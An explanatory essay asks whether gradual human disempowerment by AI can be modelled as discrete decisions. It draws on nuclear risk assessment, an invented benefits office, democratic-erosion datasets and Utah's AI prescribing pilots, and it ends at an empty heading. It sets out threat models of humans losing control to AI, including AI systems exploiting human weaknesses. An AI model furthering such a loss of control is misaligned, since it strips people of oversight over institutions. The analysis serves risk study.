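# Whether the gradual loss of human control to AI breaks down into separate decisions

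## What are gradual disempowerment and event-based risk models?

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through the incremental adoption of artificial intelligence (AI). The idea took its present form in 2025, when Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors described it as requiring neither of the two dangers that dominated discussion of catastrophic AI risk: people deliberately misusing AI, for instance to build biological weapons, and AI systems abruptly seizing power.

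Event-based risk models come from engineering. The best-developed kind is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates risk by listing sequences of events that lead to harm and giving each a probability. Nuclear regulators have used it since the 1970s, and some researchers now want to use it for AI. How well it suits gradual disempowerment depends on whether that scenario is a series of events or a condition that slowly gets worse.

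### How people would lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by claiming that today's markets, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want. They call this fit "alignment", a word AI researchers mostly use for whether a single AI system does what its designers intend. They argue that nothing built into a market or a government guarantees this fit, and they do not claim that today's institutions are just or that everyone is satisfied with them.

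Institutions serve people partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing one product over another. But institutions also need people in order to run, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more. In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worth their while to supply it, and she has money to spend mainly because she is paid for her own work. Human wants drive most of the demand in the economy, and human work provides most of the supply. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP measured by spending, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% of GDP measured by income for over a century.

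Governments similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to staff the security forces with people who might refuse an order. Ideas and customs have always depended on people too, and a creed that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, countries that live on oil or similar income, as evidence of how much society's dependence on human labour and thought matters. These states' governments need citizens' taxes less and tend to answer to citizens less. This is the argument's closest thing to a test case, but it is incomplete because an oil state still hires human police and clerks. Nobody has observed a society that could do without human labour and thought altogether, which Kulveit and colleagues say is also why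 people find the dependence so hard to notice.

AI could end institutions' reliance on people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know what to calculate. An AI system might do both. If it can do nearly all cognitive work more cheaply than a person, workers no longer receive most of the income, and people lose explicit control as well. A strike has little force when the employer has a substitute for the strikers, and a boycott matters less when households account for a smaller share of spending. Citizens may still vote, but a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care about their productivity or cooperation.

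Competition explains why people would hand over authority. A firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. A state that relies on human analysts and soldiers may fall behind one that relies on machines. Kulveit and colleagues add two less obvious pressures. Employers of human workers have to meet minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while AI systems bring few such costs. And once people expect a machine to take over a skill, they stop investing in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely.

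At this point, incentives that were always somewhat bad for people start to matter more. Media companies already test which content holds attention longest, whether or not it benefits the viewer. With far more computing power, AI systems could find human weaknesses faster than people learn to guard against them. This can happen without anyone programming an AI system to cause harm, even when the system does exactly what its owner asked and the owner is responding sensibly to the market.

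Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let institutions check one another can also work in the opposite direction. Governments regulate markets and culture constrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. They also think a remedy can make things worse, and give redistribution as an example. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI firms. People keep an income, but the state gains economic leverage over them just when it depends on them much less. The problem then is keeping the state, rather than the economy, on the side of its citizens.

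If the economy, the state and culture all drift in this way, people end up unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and they think it could plausibly end in extinction. They argue from mechanisms and give no probability of their own for the outcome. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis of accumulative AI risk is closely related, though in her version the slow damage ends in a sudden collapse.

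### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The loss of control comes in two degrees. One is relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP tends toward zero, but people live well on capital income, government transfers or a universal basic income. Growth figures are excellent, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces, until most economic activity serves purposes that no person chose.

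Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the surrounding countries. Human culture might similarly flourish beside a much larger body of machine-made work. In politics, elections would continue and human politicians would formally decide, but they would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Crime might fall and public services might improve.

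In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Supply chains for goods that only humans need become unprofitable and shrink. Entertainment might stay cheap while necessities become expensive. The law could grow too complex for citizens to follow without AI, and the state could come to treat its population as a security risk.

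People would notice hunger and repression and know that something had gone wrong, but relative disempowerment can happen while every familiar measure of welfare improves. It depends on human influence as a share of all influence. Kulveit and colleagues do not name a share at which it begins, and they list finding such thresholds as an open research question.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

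The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) breaks risk down into three questions in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024): what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. An analyst first names the outcome to avoid, which for a power plant is usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. The analyst then lists initiating events, which are events that could lead to that outcome, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. For each one, the analyst works out which further failures would have to follow for the outcome to occur.

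An event tree diagrams those possibilities. It starts from one initiating event and forks wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Under the NRC's definition in *Event tree* (2021), every path ends in a safe recovery or in core damage. A fault tree breaks down the failure at a single fork. The analyst puts that failure at the top, such as "no emergency cooling", and works backwards through the combinations of smaller faults that would produce it. The analyst joins these faults with "or" where one is enough and with "and" where several must occur together.

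This example uses invented round numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. After the break, the event tree has two branches, one where emergency cooling works and one where it fails. The fault tree gives two causes of failure, a pump that does not start (2 chances in 1,000) and a valve that stays shut (1 in 1,000). Either is enough to stop the cooling, so it fails about 3 times in 1,000. The two paths then have these frequencies:

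| Path after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works, safe recovery | 0.001 × 0.997 | 0.000997 |
| Cooling fails, core damage | 0.001 × 0.003 | 0.000003 |

Core damage by this route has a frequency of three in a million per year. With more forks the rule stays the same:

frequency of a path = frequency of the initiating event × probability of the first branch, given that event × probability of the next branch, given everything before it × …

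Analysts calculate the total frequency of core damage by adding up the frequencies of all the paths that end in it, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2020).

The words "given everything before it" matter because failures can share a cause. Suppose the plant adds a second cooling line, identical to the first, so that the core is in danger only if both fail. If the lines fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.003 × 0.003, or 9 in a million. If they share a power supply that fails 5 times in 10,000, that chance rises to roughly 509 in a million, more than fifty times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared supply. Once one line has failed, the chance that the other fails too is about one in seven. An analyst who multiplied the unconditional figures would badly understate the risk, and the NRC notes that analysts pay particular attention to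 problems that can disable several components at once.

In a PRA, analysts also estimate how likely an operator is to make a mistake, given the training, the procedures and the conditions during an accident. The results are distributions with uncertainty around them, and the uncertainty grows as the analysis moves from the reactor to the consequences of an accident. The NRC considers it relatively small for the frequency of core damage, because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well. It is largest for health effects and economic losses, which depend on factors like the wind.

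### What an analyst has to assume

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a workshop of 22 experts, describes the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale application of event trees and fault trees to a complex engineered system. It says that classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify the ways a system may fail before it does. That assumption works for pumps and valves but less well for AI systems, whose inner workings are opaque and which operate in open-ended settings. For that reason, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) have proposed a modified version of PRA in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*.

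After the Fukushima accidents of 2011, critics complained that probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) had not predicted the sequence that took place, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). George Apostolakis, then a commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was concerned that the complaint reflected a misunderstanding of what PRA models are. Whether or not the complaint was fair, a PRA's total risk estimate leaves out any accident sequence that analysts did not include in the event tree.

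The assumption also requires the analyst to specify each failure as an occurrence. This is so easy for a reactor that the requirement hardly matters there, but it matters for gradual disempowerment. "The pump does not start" is a good entry for an event tree because it happens at some moment, it has a yes-or-no answer, and what comes next depends on the answer. An event tree for gradual disempowerment would need entries of the same kind.

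### The dispute

Proponents of event-based models hold that each transfer of authority from people to AI is a choice somebody makes on a particular date, so an analyst can write the scenario as a chain of events and assign each event a probability. Those who favor gradual disempowerment models think a chain of events leaves out the cause of the harm, because no single step is decisive or harmful. They would instead model how much control people still have overall.

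Both descriptions appear in the literature, sometimes in the same work. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe permanent disempowerment as a chain in which authority is transferred, human agency erodes, and finally no realistic way back remains. A few lines later, they allow that the gradual form may involve accumulated dependence without a single decisive incident. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) does not discuss event trees, but he objects that gradual scenarios leave out human agency and conflict. Borrowing an image from a history of military technology, he writes that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. By contrast, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity losing control as local delegations accumulate, many of them rational.

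People who must assess the risk will soon need to know whether gradual disempowerment breaks down into events. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on signatories that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. It does not define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. If gradual disempowerment breaks down into events, an assessor can treat it much as the NRC treats a power plant, by listing the sequences of events that lead to harm, finding the step that contributes most to the risk, and putting a safeguard there. If it does not, the same exercise could produce a reassuringly low estimate because the analysis left out the danger.

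The choice of model also affects what an assessor should watch. An assessor using an event model would watch for particular acts, such as a ministry's decision to stop reviewing an automated system's rulings. Kulveit and colleagues instead propose tracking quantities: AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the proportion of widely consumed content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some forms of loss of control, and leave labour displacement outside their scope.

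## What would it take for the scenario to break down into decisions?

Gradual disempowerment breaks down into events in the sense that any process does, since someone could list dated changes on the way to a loss of human control. Such a list would not be a reason to think that control was lost in steps. When water leaks from a tank through a hairline crack, the level passes each millimetre mark at a definite moment, even though the tank drains almost continuously.

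The usual definition of an event in risk management is too broad to make the claim more demanding. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, quotes it as "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". This covers both a pump failing to start and the Industrial Revolution, and excludes little except conditions that do not change.

Chin sometimes uses the word "event" loosely. For each of six catastrophic risks, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence. With biological weapons, the event is easy to identify because somebody releases an agent. With gradual loss of control, the event is "AI displaces human labour", which could take decades and is not the act of any particular person. With environmental damage, Chin writes that no single event triggers the harm because it builds up continuously, but still lists the growing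 use of carbon-intensive energy as the event. This looseness matters little for Chin's purpose, which was to map qualitatively where safeguards might go, without assigning probabilities. But anyone assigning a probability to "AI displaces human labour" would first have to specify how much labour, where and by when.

### A benefits office

An invented example makes the problem easier to see. A public office decides 40,000 benefit claims a year, and over six years its director brings in AI in five stages:

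1. The AI drafts each decision, and an official reads the file and signs.
2. Officials sign the drafts in batches of fifty.
3. The AI pays small claims without a signature.
4. The AI may also refuse claims without a signature.
5. People who appeal get a review by the AI first, and reach an official only if they appeal again.

Meanwhile, experienced staff leave, and the number of people in the office who could decide a difficult case unaided falls from thirty to six. Human sign-off, the rule that an action takes effect only after a person approves it, no longer covers small payments or refusals. If the AI failed, the office could not do its work.

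The office's automation is one event if the entry reads "the office automated its decisions", and five if each of the director's orders counts. Counting each sign-off gives 40,000 events a year while officials sign every case, and 800 while they sign in batches of fifty. All these counts are correct, and which one to use depends on what the analyst wants to know.

Counting only decision events removes most of the excess. A decision event is a datable act by an identifiable person or body that changes who holds authority, taken when another option was open. This definition excludes the falling water level and Chin's displacement of labour. It also excludes most signatures, because an official who signs one more draft does not change who holds authority, but the director's five orders still count.

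Even this definition does not fully settle how finely to divide the process into decisions. The director could raise the batch size from twenty to fifty in one order, or in thirty orders that each add one case, with the same result. An analyst who chooses the division after seeing the outcome can produce almost any number of decisions. The division also affects the probability assigned to each act, which becomes a problem once the analyst puts the acts into an event tree.

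### Three claims that could be false

People who say that gradual disempowerment consists of decisions could mean at least three things that evidence might contradict. The names for them below are not established terms.

The record claim is that each loss of authority matches a decision event. To test it, an analyst has to identify the losses without looking at the director's orders, because counting every order, and nothing else, as a loss would guarantee a match. One independent test would be to slip drafts with deliberate errors into the pile and see how many the officials catch. Suppose they catch nine in ten during the first month and three in ten after a year and a half, though nobody has yet ordered batch signing and no other order explains the drop. The officials would still have their formal authority, the right to decide, but would have lost much of their real authority, the power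 to settle the outcome.

The departures raise a similar difficulty. Each resignation has a date, but somebody who leaves for a better-paid job is not choosing who will decide benefit claims. A defender of the record claim would look for an earlier decision, perhaps a meeting at which the director froze hiring. The record claim still holds if that meeting was minuted, but it is hard to defend if the subject never came up.

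"Another option was open" means only that the person could have chosen differently at the time. The other choice need not have led to a better outcome, or even a different one. The difference claim, which is separate, holds for an act if another choice would have changed later events.

The record claim can be true while the difference claim is false. Suppose the director minuted every change, including the hiring freeze, and the option she rejected each time. Now suppose she had refused to let the AI pay small claims without a signature. The ministry funds offices by the number of claims they close, and neighbouring offices that use AI close each claim at a third of the cost. A backlog builds up, and after eight months the ministry replaces the director with a successor who signs the order she refused. By the end of the sixth year the office has the same rules and the same six experienced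 staff as in the original story. Every loss of authority still has a dated act and a rejected alternative, but refusing would not have changed where the office ended up.

If the director had refused, officials would have signed small payments for another eight months. That would have affected whether the AI was paying claims unsigned that spring, but not whether the office could manage without AI at the end of the sixth year. The difference claim therefore needs to specify an outcome and a date. The answer could also change with the circumstances. If a refusal had prompted a law requiring a signature on every payment, the director's choice would have been decisive. The minutes would read the same with or without such a law, so records alone, however complete, cannot establish the difference claim.

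The model claim is that probabilities assigned to the acts predict the outcome better than a continuous index of human control does. Two offices, for example, might each have gone as far as paying small claims without a signature, but one still has 28 of its 30 experienced staff and the other has six. A forecaster who looks only at the directors' orders must give both offices the same chance, say 40%, of being unable to work without AI three years later. A forecaster who uses an index that includes experienced staff might give the first office 10% and the second 70%.

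Suppose the well-staffed office stays able to work without AI and the other does not. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, squares the gap between each probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and takes the average. Lower is better:

| Forecast from | Well-staffed office (outcome 0) | Depleted office (outcome 1) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders alone | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.60² = 0.36 | 0.26 |
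| Index with staffing | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.30² = 0.09 | 0.05 |

One can just as easily invent a case that favours the acts. Two offices might have identical staffing and catch the same share of planted errors in December, but one director has signed an order that lets the AI refuse claims from January. An index of present conditions would give both offices the same score, while a forecaster who read the orders could tell them apart. Finding out which kind of case is more common would require studying many offices, with forecasts fixed in advance.

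The model claim can also be true where the difference claim is false. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. An order to pay claims without a signature might be good evidence that an office is short of money and will soon depend on AI, even if cancelling the order would not prevent that dependence. Such signs are enough for an assessor who only wants a forecast, but one who wants to know where to put a safeguard needs acts that make a difference.

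### How political scientists record the erosion of democracy

Political scientists have faced the same choice between listing acts and measuring a condition when studying democratic erosion, the piecemeal weakening of elections, courts, the press and other institutions that let citizens control a government. In *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024) report a consensus that the decline comes in increments. They add that a country's executive often, though not always, drives it. The executive's role should make democratic erosion an easier case for the record claim than gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone trying to take power.

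The best example of an event record is the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED), compiled by a partnership of researchers, students and practitioners. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook v.7* (2025) reports a total of 22,507 events in 152 countries between 2000 and 2023. Coders read country reports and record each event's date, actor, target and description. They classify the events as precursors of erosion, symptoms of it, resistance to it or, for autocracies, events that destabilise the regime.

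What counts as one event is a convention set by the codebook. When police in Turkey arrested and harassed doctors, lawyers and journalists during June and July 2013, coders could enter all of it as one event with a start month and an end month. When a corruption case makes a government lose legitimacy, they enter two events, one for the corruption and one for the loss of legitimacy. The number of events nearly quadrupled from 5,985 in the previous version of the dataset, largely because coders began working through the annual reports of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties.

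Many of DEED's entries are not decisions. It has categories for polarisation and party weakness, and one example in its codebook is the fall in turnout in Bangladesh from 87% at the previous election to 22% in 2014, which was the sum of millions of people's choices to stay at home. DEED also has no field for whether the actor had an alternative. It therefore shows that researchers can write a slow political decline as a long list of dated entries, but the record claim requires a good deal more.

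The list also doesn't establish that its entries made a difference. The Democratic Erosion Consortium describes precursors in one place as events that "lead to" erosion and in another as events that often precede it. Only the first description is a causal claim, and a coder doesn't test that claim by filing an entry under "precursor".

The main index comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks country experts questions such as whether an election was free and fair, and combines their answers with more factual data into yearly scores. According to Baron and colleagues, it recruits at least five experts per question in each country. The scores form a curve for each country, like a chart of how much real control the officials in the benefits office still have.

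Researchers who use the curve still look for events in it. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Regime Transformation*, define episodes of regime transformation as substantial and sustained changes in either direction, and find 680 of them. Researchers again have to choose how large a change must be to count as an episode. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Autocratization Episodes* (2021) recommends a threshold of 10% for movements towards autocracy and advises researchers to check their findings against other thresholds. Using an index does not remove this choice, but it lets researchers move the threshold and see what changes, because the underlying curve stays the same.

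Event lists and indices are also less independent of each other than they look. Earlier versions of DEED covered only countries where democracy was already declining. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Learn About The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset Methodology* says that a country qualified if one of its V-Dem indices had dropped enough, so the indices determined which countries the coders searched for events. The consortium has since removed this restriction.

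### When the records disagree

In April 2024 a political science journal devoted much of an issue to whether democracy is declining worldwide. Little and Meng started the dispute with *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. They suspected that the experts behind indices like V-Dem's might have become more pessimistic while democracy stayed much the same, so they turned to indicators that require little judgement, such as whether incumbents lose elections and whether constitutions limit a leader's terms.

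They found little sign of a global decline on these indicators. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times, seriously tried to stay on 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed. Governments were jailing more journalists, but murders of journalists had fallen since about 2008. A composite of the election and constitutional indicators kept rising slowly after 2000, while the expert scores dipped in the last decade.

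Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap. Experts may have read more alarming news and rated countries lower as a result, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in election results or constitutions. They thought expert bias probably accounted for at least part of the gap. They concluded that the evidence for a global decline was too weak, but did not rule one out. Their reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), notes that all sides agree democracy is eroding or breaking down in at least some countries.

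The evidence against expert bias is suggestive at best. Gorokhovskaia (2024), writing for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, argues that most of its analysts live outside the United States, so American news coverage is less likely to have influenced their judgement. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* finds that, among experts surveyed about American democracy, those who had coded for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the rest. The paper acknowledges that this does not test the hypothesis directly. If the whole profession had become more pessimistic, comparing its members with one another would not reveal the change.

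Baron and colleagues, who include several of DEED's creators, plotted all three records for Turkey and Brazil from 2000 to 2020. In Turkey, V-Dem's score and Little and Meng's composite moved together until about 2012. Then V-Dem's score fell sharply, while the composite ended roughly where it had started. DEED has few entries for the early years and many from 2013, when the government violently put down protests, and from 2016, when it responded to a failed coup with a state of emergency and mass arrests. Neither crackdown required a ban on opposition parties or an end to term limits, so they barely changed the composite. Baron and colleagues conclude that the composite understated the decline.

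In Brazil the two measures diverged in 2016, and by 2020 V-Dem's score was at its lowest since 2000 while the composite was at its highest. The number of DEED entries rose here too, in 2018, when Jair Bolsonaro was elected president. But Baron and colleagues judge that he mostly did not act on his threats against democratic institutions, and that the experts probably overstated the decline.

The number of recorded events therefore rose in both countries, but the same researchers drew opposite conclusions. They had to judge each case by interpreting the events, because the count alone could not settle it. DEED counts a successful coup and a crackdown on a single protest as one entry each. Baron and colleagues also warn that a large total may reflect a democracy that has been poor for years rather than one that is getting worse. Turning such a list into a measure of lost control requires somebody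 to weigh the entries, which reintroduces the expert judgement that Little and Meng wanted to avoid.

The count also depends on how hard people are looking. In an earlier version of DEED, the average number of events per country, among countries with any, more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. Little and Meng argued that this rise was steeper than the fall in even the expert scores, so more intense reporting probably explained part of it. A list of decisions to hand authority to AI would likewise grow as journalists and researchers paid more attention, even if institutions were not handing over authority any faster.

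Turkey shows that indicators that look objective can mislead. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue and human politicians still formally make the decisions. An index built from election results and constitutional rules could therefore stay level, much as a record of who is entitled to sign would not have shown that officials had stopped catching errors. An expert's rating might detect the change, but it might instead reflect only the expert's worries about AI.

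None of this tests the model claim. Baron and colleagues compare the records with one another, not with a later outcome, and Little and Meng say that their composite is no substitute for existing indices in scoring a particular country in a particular year. A fair test would also have to use the lists as they stood at the time. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026), which covers another event record, allows staff to add events retroactively when their significance becomes clear only months later. Such a list will seem to predict later outcomes better than it could have at the time, because staff added some events after seeing what followed.

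## What is the case that the erosion consists of identifiable choices?

An AI system starts renewing prescriptions or approving loans only after people buy it, connect it to the records it needs and let its output take effect. Any of them could have declined. The case for breaking gradual disempowerment down into decisions rests on this fact, along with the claims that people have often resisted new machines and that a single political act has sometimes settled the course of a whole industry.

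Jedlička takes the idea from *War and Technology* (2016), in which the historian Alex Roland argues that military technologies do not develop inevitably. Roland uses the image of an open door, which people choose to open when they invent something and choose to go through when they adopt what they or others have invented. People can also pay someone else to invent what they want to adopt. Jedlička gives the internet as an example. It began as a US military project during the Cold War and later spread with the help of public research money and tax relief.

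A company that trains an AI model to read medical records makes one choice, and a hospital that lets the model discharge patients makes another. The hospital can refuse the model even after it is built, and has nothing to adopt if no company builds one. A series of events leading to a loss of control could therefore be stopped at either point.

### Resistance and its results

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios assume technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He objects that all the feedback loops in their accounts make matters worse. Companies that profit from AI, for example, use the money to influence governments and then profit more. He thinks a realistic scenario also needs feedback that works like a thermostat. As AI displaced more workers, more of them would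 strike, protest or vote for restrictions, and the displacement would slow down.

Jedlička gives several historical examples of people resisting new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters confronted the studios over the use of AI and demanded protective rules. Jedlička expects more such resistance, partly because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. He also draws on reactance, a psychological theory that people who feel somebody is taking away a freedom become motivated to get it back.

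The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice what was happening and stop it. They expect resistance to fail because companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and a government with AI surveillance could break up protests before they had any effect. Jedlička is right that their scenario has no branch in which resistance succeeds, but his examples are much stronger evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

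### Single political acts

Jedlička's railway examples are better evidence that particular acts can matter. In the 1840s British railway companies disagreed over the distance between the rails, and Parliament settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and Jedlička attributes the adoption of a common standard largely to the Union's victory.

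The Gauge Act fits the definition of a decision event, since Parliament passed it in a particular year and could have chosen otherwise. The Union's victory does not fit, because it changed the track width without being a decision about track width. Jedlička's argument requires only events like the Union's victory, whereas the claim that each loss of authority has its own decision requires many more decisions like the Gauge Act.

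Both cases involve lock-in, where a choice becomes hard to reverse because everybody has built around it. Jedlička thinks early decisions about AI could become locked in the same way. Developers have to choose whether to release a model for anyone to download or keep it behind a paid service, what data to train it on, and which instructions it should prioritize. Traces of those choices may persist in later models. If he is right, an assessor looking for important decisions should concentrate on the early ones, when changing course is still easy.

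He also points out that countries are responding to the same technology differently. The European Union has relatively strict AI laws, China has binding rules on what AI systems may generate, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. If technology or competition alone determined the outcome, these responses would probably vary less. This is some evidence that political choices matter, although different rules on paper do not show that people in Brussels will keep more real authority than people in Washington.

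### How much of the thesis anyone defends

Jedlička claims that researchers should model the future of AI as a set of branching paths, and that a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely than gradual scenarios suggest. He does not claim that every branch is a decision, and several of his mechanisms aren't, such as children growing attached to AI companions, or a bank failing because its customers believe it will fail. He acknowledges that he offers no systematic procedure for constructing scenarios. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them.

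Kulveit and colleagues include decisions in their account. They write that a state might come to exclude its citizens through systems that bypass human input as a source of error or delay, "or even" through explicit policy decisions to remove people from critical processes. The phrase "or even" suggests that they see an explicit decision as the more extreme route. But managers and officials make choices throughout their scenario. Kulveit and colleagues expect most of them to choose the same way, because competitors will displace those who hold out.

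*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closest to stating the thesis. It describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each justified by savings in time or money. It also argues that replacing human managers will come to seem inevitable, since anyone who keeps them will suffer economically. The first point supports the record claim, that each loss of authority matches a specific decision, but the second casts doubt on the difference claim, that choosing otherwise would have changed what followed. None of these works defends both claims for the whole process.

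Sienicki and Sienicki explain that blocking a step essential to one path reduces the risk along that path, though other routes to the same outcome may stay open. They also argue that handing a task to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A useful list of decisions should therefore record whether each one can be undone.

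### Would people with good advice refuse?

In online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, critics raised an objection that would strengthen the case that the loss of control consists of separate decisions. Suppose researchers learn to build AI systems that reliably serve the person they work for. A shareholder or a minister could then ask her AI how a proposed arrangement would affect her influence. If she learned that she would lose influence, she would choose something else. Company boards and governments have a great deal of power to lose, so they would have strong reason to ask.

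On this view, people would give up authority only if they knew they were doing so, and most would choose not to. Some critics find it more plausible that a few people would use AI to seize power from everyone else. Such a power grab would be easier to break down into deliberate acts than the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Defenders of the gradual scenario reply that many AI systems will serve companies and ministries instead of individuals. An employee who asks the company's AI whether to resist the company's plans may not get impartial advice. They also doubt that good advice solves problems that require many parties to act together. Two states in an arms race might each have an honest AI adviser that correctly warns that disarming alone would be dangerous. It is an open question whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone's advisers improve, and some defenders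 admit that their view depends on the answer.

The objection works best where one person or body can make the decision alone. For example, a minister who learns that a waiver will take authority away from doctors can refuse to sign it, but a firm can do much less on learning that its whole industry is becoming dependent on AI.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Officials in Utah recently had to make this kind of decision. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so AI can take over the task only if somebody sets those laws aside. The law firm Holland & Knight's summary *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) traces the state's power to do this to Senate Bill 149 of 2024. The law lets two state agencies, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing, sign agreements with companies that want to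 test an AI service. The state then stops enforcing specified rules against those companies, which is called a regulatory sandbox.

The first such agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* dates the pilot's start to December 2025, while most other reports give January 2026. The pilot covered 190 common drugs at launch and excluded pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections. The AI checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and recommends renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Under the launch terms, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and the AI would then handle that class alone.

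The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Eleven members wrote to the state asking it to stop the pilot, in March according to Perrone or in April according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The board argued that renewing a prescription safely means reassessing the patient, because side effects and drug interactions can appear later. The state refused, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, but it removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

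On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. Expect Fitness uses AI to plan pelvic floor therapy, and August AI refills existing prescriptions. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic, because its AI can write a first prescription for any of eight acne creams and gels after analysing photographs of the patient's face. The main decisions on prescribing are these:

| Decision | Who and when | What moved | The other option | How to reverse it |
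|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 149 | Legislature, 2024 | Officials gained the power to suspend rules for chosen companies | Enforce the rules against everyone | Repeal the law |
| Doctronic agreement | State officials, December 2025 or January 2026 | AI screens renewals and recommends an answer | Leave renewals to doctors | End the pilot |
| Removal of two drugs | State officials, 2026 | Doctors alone handle these renewals again | Keep the full list | Put the drugs back |
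| August AI agreement | State officials, announced October 2026 | AI handles refills, and a prescriber approves them beforehand at first | Leave refills to prescribers | End the pilot, or refuse to let the company reduce review |
| Nolla agreement | State officials, announced October 2026 | AI prescribes acne treatments, with prior approval for the first 100 patients only | Require prior approval for every patient | Let the agreement lapse after one year |

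Each of these is a decision event, and people who objected could see what they were objecting to. Their objections had some effect beyond the two drugs. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before getting approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This is the dampening feedback that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios. It changed the terms on which AI entered the clinic, but by November the state had gone from one approved pilot to four.

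The table omits the state's refusal to halt the Doctronic pilot because the refusal did not change who held authority. But it had a known decision-maker and an obvious alternative, and it may have mattered more than the removal of two drugs. A list restricted to changes in authority will leave out decisions not to reverse earlier changes.

### When the doctor's approval ends

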